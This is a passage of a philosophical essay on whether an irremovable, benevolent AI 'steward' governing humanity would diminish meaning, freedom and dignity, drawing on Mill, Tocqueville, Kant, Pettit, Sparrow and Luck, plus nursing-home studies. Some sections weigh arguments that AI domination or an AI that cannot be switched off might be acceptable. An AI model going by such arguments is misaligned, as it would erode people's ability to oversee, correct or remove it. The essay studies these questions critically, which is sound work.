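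### Mill's good despot

In the nineteenth century people often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. John Stuart Mill called this a pernicious mistake in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He first assumed, for the sake of argument, that the despot would provide good laws, honest officials and light taxes. He observed that this was a huge concession, because the despot would have to see everything with only twenty-four hours in a day. A steward that can attend to everywhere at once doesn't have that difficulty, so the rest of Mill's argument applies to it better than to any king.

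Mill thought the result would be one man of superhuman mental activity managing the affairs of a passive people. He argued that hardly anyone takes the trouble to think hard unless the thinking may have some practical use. The despot's subjects would still need some intelligence to run their households, and a few scholars would study for pleasure. But most people would understand public affairs only as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. Their feelings would shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action", and a person who has nothing to do for their country will stop caring about it. Even religion would be reduced to a private concern with one's own salvation.

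Mill was too pessimistic about how many people will think hard without a practical purpose. Chess players do, and there are far more of them than the few minds in a generation he allowed for. He is more convincing about public affairs. Nerys learned how rivers behave because she had to vote on a wall, and she is unlikely to have read the engineers' reports for fun.

His claim about feeling is harder to judge. Millions of people care about football clubs whose results they can't affect, so caring doesn't always depend on action. Nerys will probably go on caring about her valley, where she still sings at the funerals. She has less reason to think about a drought on another continent once the steward deals with droughts, and this concern for strangers seems most likely to fade.

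Mill made an exception for a temporary dictator who used his power to remove obstacles to freedom, as Solon did in Athens. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, also defended despotic rule over peoples he thought unready to govern themselves, provided that the ruler was preparing them to do so. A steward might say that the whole human race is unready to govern itself. By Mill's standard, the steward would then have to prepare people to take over from it, which it does not plan to do.

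### Arendt on public happiness

Mill valued political activity mostly for its effect on people's minds and characters. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought it was good in itself. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished action from the labour that keeps bodies alive and from the work that makes lasting things such as tables and poems. People act, in her sense, when they speak and start something new among equals who see matters differently and are free to answer back. She thought that acting in this way shows who a person is, as distinct from what they are good at. In *On Revolution* (1963) she wrote that American colonists went to their town assemblies partly because they enjoyed the debates, and that they called this enjoyment "public happiness".

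Arendt also described a life much like that in the reserved domains. The French, she wrote, had lost a great public realm and become masters of being happy among small things, within their own four walls, with a dog, a cat and a flowerpot. She saw the charm of this way of life but didn't think charm could make it public.

Nerys knows what Arendt meant. During the argument about the flood wall, she changed two stubborn members' minds. It probably didn't affect the result, but she remembers that evening better than most concerts.

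Even so, Arendt's views don't fully support critics who want people to be authors of history. She held that people aren't even the authors of their own life stories, because others respond to their actions in ways they can't foresee. On her account, the good lies in taking part, whatever the result. A meeting about the fair could provide some of that good, as long as the members care about the fair and actually make the decisions about it.

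Arendt would probably have found the fair too trivial, though she also left a good deal to administrators. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, her friend the novelist Mary McCarthy asked what people were supposed to discuss in public if social questions didn't belong there. Arendt answered that providing enough decent housing was a social problem, which she thought experts could largely work out, but whether the housing should be racially integrated was a political question. By that test, the height of a flood wall is an administrative matter that could be left to the steward. Whether to build a wall at all or give up the lower street to the river is a political question, but the steward took over that decision too.

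### The case for private life

Epicurus, who taught in a garden at Athens around 300 BC, advised his followers to stay out of politics and live unnoticed. He thought a good life needed freedom from pain and fear, plain food and, above all, friends. He also thought the desire for power has no natural limit, so people who give in to it never have enough. His Roman follower Lucretius compared Sisyphus to a politician who keeps seeking election and losing.

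Ancient critics complained that Epicureans talked in their garden while relying on other people to hold office and defend the city. This complaint no longer applies under the steward, which defends the city without anyone's help. But Epicurus's friends had chosen to withdraw from public life. The steward takes little from people who would have made the same choice, but it deprives anyone with a taste for public life of the life she would have chosen.

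Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French writer and politician, made a more political case for private life in an 1819 lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. Citizens of the ancient republics debated war and peace in the public square, voted on laws and judged their officials, but the community could interfere with almost anything they did. In Sparta, Constant said, a musician couldn't add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Modern people, he said, want "the enjoyment of security in private pleasures". He attributed the change to the size of modern states, where each citizen's share of power is too small to notice, and to commerce, which gives people a love of independence and much else to do. He added that Athenians had time for the public square because slaves did their work.

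By this reckoning Nerys has the half of liberty that suits modern people, the freedom to live her private life as she likes. But Constant also warned that people absorbed in private life would too easily give up their share of power to rulers eager to spare them every trouble except obeying and paying. He thought they needed political liberty to protect their private liberty. That reason is much weaker when the steward is perfect by stipulation. But he also called political liberty the most effective means of self-development people have, and the steward's perfection doesn't answer that argument. Mill would argue something similar some forty years later.

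### Tocqueville on freedom in small things

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville tried to imagine what despotism would look like among peaceful and fairly equal people. Its power would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep people safe, foresee their needs and manage their main concerns, like a parent who tried to keep the children from ever growing up. Each person would live apart from the rest and treat their own children and friends as the whole of mankind. This power would rarely force anyone to do anything, but it would gradually soften people's wills.

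Most of this could describe the steward. The big difference is that Tocqueville's power covers society with a net of small, complicated rules, while the steward leaves small matters alone. Tocqueville thought subjection did the most damage in small matters, and was inclined to think "freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones". He argued that petty control never makes people angry enough to rebel, but thwarts them so often that they eventually stop using their wills. Obedience in a few great matters is required only rarely, and of few people. If he was right, the hundred things Nerys decides in an ordinary week do more to keep her able to use her will than a vote every few years would.

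Tocqueville made that remark on the condition that people could be sure of the small freedoms without having the great ones, and a defender of the steward who quotes the remark should quote the condition too. A perfect steward will never take the small freedoms away, so in one sense the condition holds. But the residents cannot secure those freedoms themselves, which matters a good deal for their dignity.

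Tocqueville also compared versions of this mild despotism. In one, people elect their guardian. He thought this wouldn't save them, because people who had given up managing their own daily affairs would soon be unfit to choose who governs them. He still greatly preferred it to a version in which a person or body that answered to no one held all the powers of government. He thought that version, which is the steward's, would be the worst of all. His argument therefore supports the steward's choice of what to leave to people, but counts against its holding the remaining powers without answering to anyone.

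Some of his "little things" were public. He complained that governments considered citizens unfit to run minor affairs that called only for good sense, and he wanted to give part of the administration to bodies of ordinary citizens. A small town's flood wall is one example. The steward could return control of the wall to the town and still make every large decision. The wall would be worse, and some winters kitchens would flood. Mair's patients never agreed to worse nursing on Thursdays, but the people of the lower street could at least vote on whether to take the risk.

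### One share in eight billion

Defenders of the steward can also fall back on Beren's point that almost no individual influences the course of civilization even now. About individuals that is true. If the world's eight billion people had equal shares in control of the future, the steward's arrival would change the figures like this:

| | Before the steward | Under the steward |
|---|---|---|
| One person's share | 1/8,000,000,000 | 0 |
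| Everyone's shares added together | 1 | 0 |

Each person loses almost no control, even though humanity loses all it had. Parfit warned against dismissing effects because each one is too small to notice. If a thousand torturers each press a button that adds imperceptibly to a victim's pain, the victim still ends up in agony. But that victim feels all the pain, while nobody feels the whole of humanity's loss of control. That loss can count for much in Nerys's own life only if belonging to a people who govern themselves matters to her beyond her own share of control.

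This may well matter to her. In 1791 and 1792 some 300,000 people in Britain, by one campaigner's estimate, gave up sugar grown by slaves. No single family's boycott made any difference to the trade. Yet when Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, each family could truthfully say that it had taken part in the campaign, and some were probably as proud of that as of anything they ever did. The steward's residents can't expect a campaign like this to decide anything, because the steward has either already ended the wrong or considered the matter and declined to act.

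Shares also get larger as groups get smaller. Suppose Nerys's council had eleven members and the other ten voted as if each had tossed a coin. Her vote would decide the result whenever they split five to five:

chance of a five–five split = 252 / 1,024 ≈ 25%

If a million other people voted by tossing coins, one voter's chance of deciding the result would be about 1 in 1,250, and it would be far lower in a real referendum where opinion leaned one way. One person therefore has the most influence in local decisions, which are also the ones the steward could most safely give back.

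Critics exaggerate how much control humanity had before. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design. Nobody decided to start the industrial revolution or to warm the planet with it. People made history together but didn't steer it very well, so the 1 in the table is too high. The steward ends this rather poor control, but also any prospect of improving it.

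Some people have also lost more than an equal share. In 1980 Lech Wałęsa, an electrician, led a strike at the Gdańsk shipyard that helped bring down communist rule in Poland. Although hardly any electrician would ever do such a thing, the steward removes the possibility for all of them.

### Happiness in the Swiss cantons

If having a say greatly improved people's lives, we would expect people with more say to be happier. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its 26 cantons give citizens very different powers to propose laws and force referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (1999, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2000), Frey and Stutzer used a 1992 survey of 6,134 residents. They scored each canton from 1 to 6 on how easily its citizens could bring a measure to a vote, based on factors such as how many signatures they needed and how long they had to collect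 them.

Each extra point on this index went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who were completely satisfied with their lives, after adjusting for age, income, work and family. The predicted gap between Geneva (1.75 on the index) and Basel-Land (5.69) was 11 percentage points. By comparison, being out of work lowered the share by 21 percentage points.

Better government could explain this pattern as easily as the satisfaction of taking part. To tell the two apart, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners, who lived under the same cantonal governments but generally couldn't vote. An extra point on the index went with a rise of 3.4 percentage points among the Swiss and only 1.0 among foreigners. They concluded that about two thirds of the benefit came from taking part in decisions. The comparison is ingenious, but the evidence is thin, because the sample had only 743 foreigners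 and a direct test of the difference between the two groups wasn't significant even at the 10% level.

Later studies didn't confirm the main result either. The cantons with the strongest popular rights are mostly German-speaking, and German speakers might be more satisfied for other reasons. Frey and Stutzer had checked for this and still found an effect. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust link once they took language into account, and none within any language group. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used data on 5,565 people from a 2006 survey. Popular rights predicted life satisfaction at first, but none of the 12 models that allowed for cantonal language, religion or finances showed a substantial positive effect. The index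 of popular rights correlates so strongly with the share of German speakers (0.82) that their effects are hard to separate.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter did find that more frequent cantonal votes went with greater satisfaction with how Swiss democracy works. Satisfaction was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 12 votes a year than with one. Swissinfo's *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used*, however, reports that having the rights matters more for this satisfaction than using them. People who were more satisfied with their democracy were only slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.09). Foreigners were more satisfied than the Swiss with Swiss democracy and less satisfied with life. Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that an effect on people's personal lives was unlikely, especially if politics is secondary for most of them.

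*The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society* (Fischer, 2005) describes research on about 40 nations in which the link between democracy and happiness was no longer statistically significant once researchers accounted for national income.

These studies offer little evidence about losing politics altogether, since even the citizens of Geneva could elect a government and call referendums. They also surveyed life satisfaction, which isn't the same as meaning. But they do count against the idea that most people's contentment depends closely on how large a say they have. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also cite American research in which most people didn't care about politics or want a more direct voice in it.

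The evidence is more favorable to Mill's claim about people's minds. According to several studies that Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter cite, citizens who vote on more issues know more about politics and are more interested in it, though other researchers doubt that direct democracy educates people as much as its admirers say.

### When songs change what people want

In 1988 crowds of Estonians, 300,000 people by some estimates, gathered at the song festival grounds in Tallinn to sing for their country's freedom. Estonia became independent three years later. The songs contributed to this, as did the collapse of the Soviet Union. Choirs had helped keep the wish for independence alive through decades when nobody could vote for it. Parents change society more slowly than choirs do, but probably change it more. Over a few generations, what they teach their children determines what a whole society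 thinks about slavery, divorce or the treatment of animals.

The steward leaves art and the upbringing of children to people, so it must decide what to do when these change what people want from it. Mill described a similar difficulty for a lenient despot who allows a free press and elected councils. Public opinion then forms, and sooner or later the majority opposes him. He must either give way and become a constitutional king, crush the opposition, or enter a long quarrel with his people that he will lose. Mill was writing about opinion on government measures, so applying his argument to art and upbringing is an inference.

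Suppose the steward intends to settle the planets of other stars. Ifan's generation grows up with songs and bedtime stories that treat those planets as something to leave alone, and forty years later most people oppose settling them. If the steward drops the plan, people who only sang and told stories have changed the long-term course of civilization, and the second premise of the sandbox objection is false. If it goes ahead, the limits on their freedom are as real as critics say. The steward would also be doing something enormous in humanity's name that most people didn't want, which is hard to reconcile with its benevolence.

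The steward could avoid the choice by keeping such songs from catching on, but then art would no longer be a reserved domain. More plausibly, it would grant some wishes and refuse others, as sensible parents do. People would then influence history without controlling it. Their influence would depend on how often their wishes led the steward to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, so they would have none if it granted only the wishes it already agreed with.

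The wish for self-government would be especially hard to grant. Mill believed that any education worth the name eventually makes people want to control their own affairs, and he noted that the Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. If Ifan and his friends grow up singing about a council that used to look after a river, they may ask for control of it. The steward could grant that request, but if it kept granting others like it, it would soon stop being the steward.

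## Dignity under a power that cannot be removed

If Ifan's generation did ask for the river back, nobody could make the steward hand it over, or replace the steward for refusing. Some philosophers think this powerlessness is an affront to people's dignity, even if the steward grants every sensible request. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by dignity.

### Four senses of dignity

In one sense, dignity is a worth that every human being has and cannot lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* connects this worth with a rational being's capacity to govern itself morally and set its own ends. Torture doesn't reduce this worth, and is so wrong partly because the victim still has it. The steward can't take Nerys's dignity away either, though it might fail to respect it.

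Dignity can also mean a person's standing as an equal, which others can take away. Jews in Germany lost much of that standing in September 1935, when the Nuremberg Laws made them subjects instead of citizens. Another meaning is self-government, which includes running one's own affairs and having a say in shared ones. Nerys still runs her own affairs, but the only shared ones she now has a say in are the fair and the benches.

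Self-respect is different again, because it is an attitude people take towards themselves. At sixteen Frederick Douglass, who was enslaved in Maryland, fought off a farmer known for breaking the will of slaves. Douglass wrote that however long he might remain a slave in form, he would never again be one in fact. He legally remained property for another twelve years, until British supporters bought his freedom in 1846. The fight had restored his self-respect without giving him any standing. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined the reverse case of a wife who has the same legal rights as her husband but always defers to him because she thinks her own wishes count for less.

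The steward reduces self-government by taking over public decisions, and the residents' self-respect will depend partly on how they view this loss. It is harder to say whether people can have equal standing when one power rules them all.

### Kant on paternal government

Kant made the classic case against a kind ruler in his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*. He based a lawful state on three principles: people's freedom as human beings, their equality as subjects, and their independence as citizens who share in making the law. Freedom means that each person may seek happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others free to do the same. Kant called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects would have to wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and depend on his kindness for wanting them to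 be happy at all.

Kant objected to a ruler who decides what makes people happy, even if that ruler judges well. He thought the purpose of law was to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, and that no law could rest on happiness because people disagree about what it is. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* adds that Kant contrasted the despot with a "patriotic" sovereign, who treats citizens as independent people able to decide what makes them happy.

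Unlike Kant's father, the steward leaves Nerys to find happiness in her own way within the reserved domains. But she still depends on its kindness and has no part in making its laws. Kant distinguished citizens, who help to make the law, from people who merely benefit from its protection. Everyone under the steward is in the second group. Kant put women there, along with servants, labourers and barbers, because he thought a citizen had to be his own master. He admitted that this was hard to define, and few people would now draw the line where he did.

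Elsewhere in the essay, Kant poses a problem for critics who appeal to him. He thought that a people may never overthrow its ruler, even a tyrant, because somebody would have to judge between them, and somebody else would have to stand above that judge. The people's only safeguard was "freedom of the pen", the right to publish their complaints. So Kant didn't object to a ruler merely because nobody could rightfully remove him. His defence of the pen also applies poorly to the steward. He argued that a ruler needs to hear complaints because he can make mistakes, and that denying this treats him as more than human.

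Kant's stronger argument against the steward concerns its permanence. He held that a ruler may not impose on a people any law that they could not impose on themselves. His example is a law that fixes a church's doctrines for ever. No people could rightly make such a law, because it would prevent their descendants from correcting its mistakes. Even if every adult alive had voted for the steward, they would have done much the same to Ifan, who at forty could not undo their decision even if everyone then alive agreed with him. A steward that needed a new mandate every twenty years would avoid this objection, provided it really left when it lost the vote.

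Kant also thought that nobody could become like a domestic animal, kept without consent, even with a guarantee that no one would maim or kill them. Writers on AI have revived the comparison.

### Sparrow on kind masters

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have responded by trying to make sure that a superintelligent AI would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it meets three conditions:

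1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference, as Pettit (2026) defines it in *Domination and Subordination*, includes removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it and making a credible threat. He uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, not unreasonable, so even a wise and generous power can be arbitrary. His favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. In *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, Pettit explains that the law lets her husband Torvald decide whether she may leave the house, whom she may see and which church she may attend. Torvald dotes on her and lets her do as she likes. Pettit says that she has free rein but not freedom, like a horse whose rider slackens the reins but stays in the saddle.

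The steward meets all three conditions. It could ban Nerys's choir tomorrow, nobody could stop it, and without the ban she could choose to sing in a choir.

Sparrow thinks benevolence doesn't change this, because freedom has to be robust. If Nerys can sing only while the steward is willing, she loses that freedom as soon as it changes its mind. Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about someone's power. One is that they might use it, which matters less as that becomes less likely. The other is that they have the power at all, which remains a reason to worry however unlikely they are to use it. A perfect steward removes the first worry, so Sparrow's case against it depends entirely on the second.

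The second worry is different from the first, though the two are easy to confuse. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave with a kindly master will still adjust his behaviour to suit the master, in case the master steps in. Sparrow likewise expects people to pander to a friendly AI as dogs and cats pander to their owners. But people would gain nothing by flattering a perfect steward, and would have nothing to fear if they didn't.

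Suppose, though, that Mair's husband had a legal document allowing him to cancel any decision she made, and that she was certain he would never use it. She would probably still want him to tear it up. If he refused, she would wonder what he wanted it for. The power itself therefore seems to matter, even if there is no chance he will use it. But the steward has a justification that the husband lacks, because without its power there might be wars.

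Sparrow next considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and then carries out their wishes. He agrees that AI can be a useful tool for human ends. But he says that a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who are not convinced by its reasons must be able to check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any such attempt. A steward that held a referendum on every question and obeyed every result would therefore still dominate people, because it could ignore the next result.

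This makes two very different stewards sound alike. Nerys would have far more influence under the steward that held referendums, and many people would be happy to live under it. Pettit's theory can allow for the difference, since he thinks domination comes in degrees, but Sparrow doesn't say how much would be tolerable.

According to Sparrow, people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests were wrong.

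Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's "eyeball test": free people can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference. Sparrow says that nobody could pass this test with a superintelligence, because nobody would be its equal. This partly confuses power with ability. Nerys can look a Nobel prizewinner in the eye, because the prizewinner can't tell her what to do. She fails the test with the steward because of its power, as she would with a stupid dictator.

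Nerys might pass the test with other people more easily than before, since the steward guarantees her an income and no employer or landlord could frighten her. This matters on Niko Kolodny's rival theory. *The Pecking Order* (2023) argues that people rightly resent ranking below another person. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to call somebody inferior to a collective body such as a state. People may still be inferior to the state's officials, because those officials are other people. The steward has no officials, so if machines, like states, can't be anybody's social superior, it could rule Nerys without making her inferior to anyone.

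Pettit objects that on Kolodny's theory Torvald could solve Nora's problem just by having enough goodwill. The objection is fair, but Kolodny explains why many people would mind being ruled by a neighbour more than by a machine. The steward could make its residents more fully equal to one another than the members of any society have been, but none of them would have any control over the power that secured that equality.

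### A right or a permission

The steward decides which matters to leave to people, so Nerys acts in the reserved domains by permission. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility of an AI that leaves people free in areas that matter less to it, then gradually narrows that freedom. A perfect steward wouldn't do this, but the residents couldn't stop it if it did.

One way to tell a right from a permission is to ask whether gratitude would be appropriate. Nerys doesn't thank her neighbours for leaving her piano where it is, because the piano is hers. If she feels grateful to the steward for leaving the choir alone, she is treating her freedom to sing as a favour from them. Kant observed that "gracious", unlike "kind", properly describes only a ruler whom nobody has the right to coerce.

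The steward could publish a charter promising never to enter the reserved domains. Like its other stable rules, this would help people plan their lives. But if no court could enforce it, the charter would be only a very reliable promise, not a right in Pettit's sense. He thinks citizens can avoid domination by their state only if they control it together. They need elections, a constitution that divides the state's powers, and the freedom to challenge the state in the courts and on the streets. They should share this control equally enough to pass what he calls the "tough-luck test". If the state decides to build a prison behind someone's house, that person should have good reason to think they were just unlucky and the decision didn't depend on anyone's ill will.

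Suppose the steward floods Nerys's favourite crag to make a reservoir. She knows the steward bears her no ill will, so in one way she has better reason than any citizen today to put the loss down to bad luck. But Pettit's test is for a system in which people share control, and Nerys had no share in this decision. The lack of hostility doesn't mean she was treated as one of the people entitled to make it.

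Now suppose the steward gives the residents a switch to turn it off by majority vote. Rost warns that a formal power to override an AI isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do. After fifty years of the steward, however, the residents might no longer know how to manage the river, and they could use the switch only by accepting a flood. For the switch to protect anyone's rights, people would have to keep practising the work that the steward does better.

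Rost thinks that better institutions alone can't solve this problem, because Pettit's theory assumed that people could roughly understand whoever they were trying to check. That may be too pessimistic, since a patient can dismiss a surgeon without understanding surgery, as long as another surgeon is available. Rost himself suggests using several AIs that check one another. But if the residents couldn't choose between them, they might only have more masters.

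### If the ruler were God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether Sparrow's argument proves too much. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, sets it out like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
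4. Therefore they should not want such an AI to exist.

If the AI were replaced with God, Sparrow's argument would imply that people should not want God to exist. Luck thinks this would surprise many of Sparrow's sympathizers. The God he has in mind is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, and could intervene in the world but might never do so. Luck then looks for a difference between God and the AI that would let someone accept the argument about AI but reject the one about God.

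God's perfect goodness doesn't make God's power relevantly different from the AI's, since Sparrow says that benevolence doesn't prevent domination. God might consult people before acting, such as before flooding the world, but they could no more overthrow God than they could overthrow the AI, and nobody would pass the eyeball test with God. Perhaps the difference is that God could never want to do wrong. Sparrow doubted that a machine with built-in limits of this kind would be an agent, but Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. If God can be an agent without being able to want evil, perhaps an AI can too.

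Since he finds no difference that helps, Luck suggests giving up the premise that people should want to be free, at least without qualification. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its comfort. People destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless the AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is plainly better, although the AI dominates humanity in it. In his view, people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while a good enough power can still step in when that is right. He thinks such a power should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

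Some philosophers would accept the conclusion about God, so they would not see Luck's comparison as an objection to Sparrow. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Guy Kahane has argued that someone could reasonably prefer a world without God, partly because God's existence would make people subordinate to a moral superior.

The steward also differs from God in a way that Luck doesn't discuss. Believers don't usually think that God took over decisions that people used to make, but the steward did, and people presumably built it. Someone might be glad to have been born into a universe with a God and still refuse to build a ruler for their grandchildren.

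Luck's example also justifies much less power than the steward has. His AI steps in to prevent an atrocity against others. Even Kant might accept that, because he allowed coercion that protects other people's freedom. It doesn't follow that the AI should also set everyone's income and manage the river. Luck borrows Anca Gheaus's idea that parents should raise children in the least dominating way that still gives them proper care. By that standard, the steward should hold only the powers it needs to prevent disasters, and give the flood wall back to the town.

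Luck doesn't claim that a friendly AI would be good, and he isn't confident it would be the right kind of ruler. He also admits that people would lose some freedom under it. So if he is right, the steward may be worth having, but it still dominates Nerys.

### Depending on other people

Another objection comes from philosophers who write about care. Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha loves music but can't speak and needs help with almost everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that theories of equality leave out people like Sesha and those who look after them, and that everyone has a claim to respect as some mother's child. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre complained that philosophers discuss ill and disabled people as if the rest of humanity were always healthy. Everyone begins life dependent, and most people end it that way. If Sesha can depend on others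 for nearly everything without losing her dignity, it is hard to see how Nerys could lose hers by depending on the steward.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dignity means looking after oneself. It also supports the claim that people have a worth they can't lose, whatever they are able to do. Sparrow's argument is compatible with both points. Pettit distinguishes self-sufficiency from "independency", his term for not being subject to another's will. Before the steward, a patient on Mair's ward might have needed her for every glass of water, but Mair couldn't do as she liked, because relatives could complain and a court could punish her.

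Disabled campaigners in Berkeley, California, made a similar distinction in the 1970s. Many of them needed help to wash and dress, but they wanted to choose and dismiss their helpers, which they called independent living. In *Care and its constraints*, Jørgensen observes that many care theorists share Pettit's concern about domination, although his theory seems to leave no room for friendly hand-holding as a public task.

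Young children are a harder case for Sparrow, because they can't dismiss anyone. Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' unchecked power would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. Parents therefore dominate their children to some extent, but few people think a well-loved child has been denied dignity. So domination doesn't always damage a person's standing.

But domination could still damage Nerys's standing. Ifan will grow up, and until then teachers, doctors and courts can act for him if Nerys treats him badly. Nobody can act for Nerys against the steward, and she will never grow out of its care. She is also an adult who can manage her own life, so treating her as a child would be insulting. A defender might reply that she is a child compared with the steward, an argument that Luck mentions but doesn't make. It isn't very convincing, since parents have authority because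 young children can't yet run their own lives, not because parents are cleverer. A genius has no right to run a slower neighbour's life, and Rost cites David Estlund's name for the mistake of thinking otherwise, the "expert/boss fallacy".

### Meaning without equal standing

After the fight, Douglass's owner hired him out to another farmer, and Douglass began secretly teaching other enslaved people to read on Sundays. At one time he had more than forty pupils, all of whom risked a whipping to come. He later called it the sweetest work he had ever been blessed with. Wolf's and Metz's theories both imply that this work gave his life a great deal of meaning, although the law still treated him as property.

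We can just as easily imagine someone with full standing and little meaning. A man with a private income, a vote and no boss might spend thirty years watching programmes he doesn't enjoy and seeing nobody. No one dominates him, and he could look anyone in the eye.

The fourth premise of the sandbox objection is that both meaning and dignity require real authorship. These cases are a reason to split it into a claim about meaning and a claim about dignity. Douglass had no control over the laws he lived under, and his life was meaningful anyway. But he didn't have the standing of an equal, and nothing he achieved on those Sundays could have given it to him.

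The residents have a master in Pettit's sense, but they have lost less standing than Douglass did. Nobody can sell Nerys, beat her or send Ifan away, and the steward treats her no worse than anyone else. Sparrow's claim that a friendly AI would make people its slaves therefore suggests too great a loss. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept the smaller loss in return for an end to war. Pointing out how happy and busy the residents are wouldn't settle the matter, since Douglass was planning his escape in the same months that he was running his school.

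## What studies of limited freedom have found

Nobody has lived under a steward yet, but psychologists and economists have studied people in nursing homes, in unemployment and at play, where somebody else made the large decisions or nobody needed their work. Mill predicted that people with no say in public affairs would become passive, and these studies can test a similar claim. They can't show whether anyone's life is meaningful, because they measure health and how people say they feel, and someone who is deceived, like the husband in Nozick's example, can sincerely say that his life is going well.

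### A plant and a film night

A good nursing home is a little like the steward's world, in that kind and competent staff take care of safety, meals and medicine, and leave residents a few minor choices. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that residents decline partly because they have almost nothing to decide, and that giving them more decisions might reverse the decline. They chose two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and randomly assigned a different treatment to each.

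At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their own furniture, choose a plant to look after, and decide which of two nights to see a film. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for them. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose the film night.

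Three weeks later, residents of the fourth floor were doing better on alertness, activity and general well-being. Langer and Rodin counted 93% of them as improved, and 71% of those on the second floor as worse. Happiness changed much less. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, but about half the residents had no score.

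A follow-up in 1977 made the experiment famous. Within eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died, against 13 of the 44 on the second. Rodin and Langer reported a clearly significant difference, but the next year they published a correction that lowered their test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74, as the psychologist Green (2014) explains. If the treatment did nothing, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, so it doesn't justify Hall's conclusion in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect on deaths. But the result depends on about three deaths, since with equal death rates about ten people would have died on the fourth floor instead of seven.

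Hall's complaint about the design is better. Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors, not individual residents, so the fourth floor might have done better because it had fitter residents, more sunshine or nicer staff. The usual tests ignore this problem, so even the corrected figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Researchers still cite the experiment with confidence. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, for example, credits it with demonstrating the health benefits of giving residents more discretion.

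Later experiments mostly support Langer and Rodin's findings, but they aren't much stronger as evidence. World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes one with 40 residents in Ohio. Some heard a talk about making their own decisions and took charge of a bird feeder at their window, others heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and the rest heard nothing. The average happiness that residents with bird feeders reported rose from 4.07 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale, while the other groups barely changed. But the staff thought the residents who had heard nothing had improved by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than those with bird feeders. Perhaps some residents with bird feeders told the interviewer what they thought the administrator wanted to hear.

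Knight, Haslam and Haslam (2010, *In home or at home?*) studied a decision that people made together. They involved 27 residents of one floor in choosing the décor of a new care home in south-west England, while residents of another floor had no say. Four months after the move, the people who had helped to choose felt closer to staff and neighbours, used the communal rooms more and reported better well-being. Comparing two floors has the weakness already described. Still, the décor, like the benches that Nerys's council looks after, matters little to the wider world, so the result gives some support to the idea that people can get much of what is good about politics from deciding trivial matters together.

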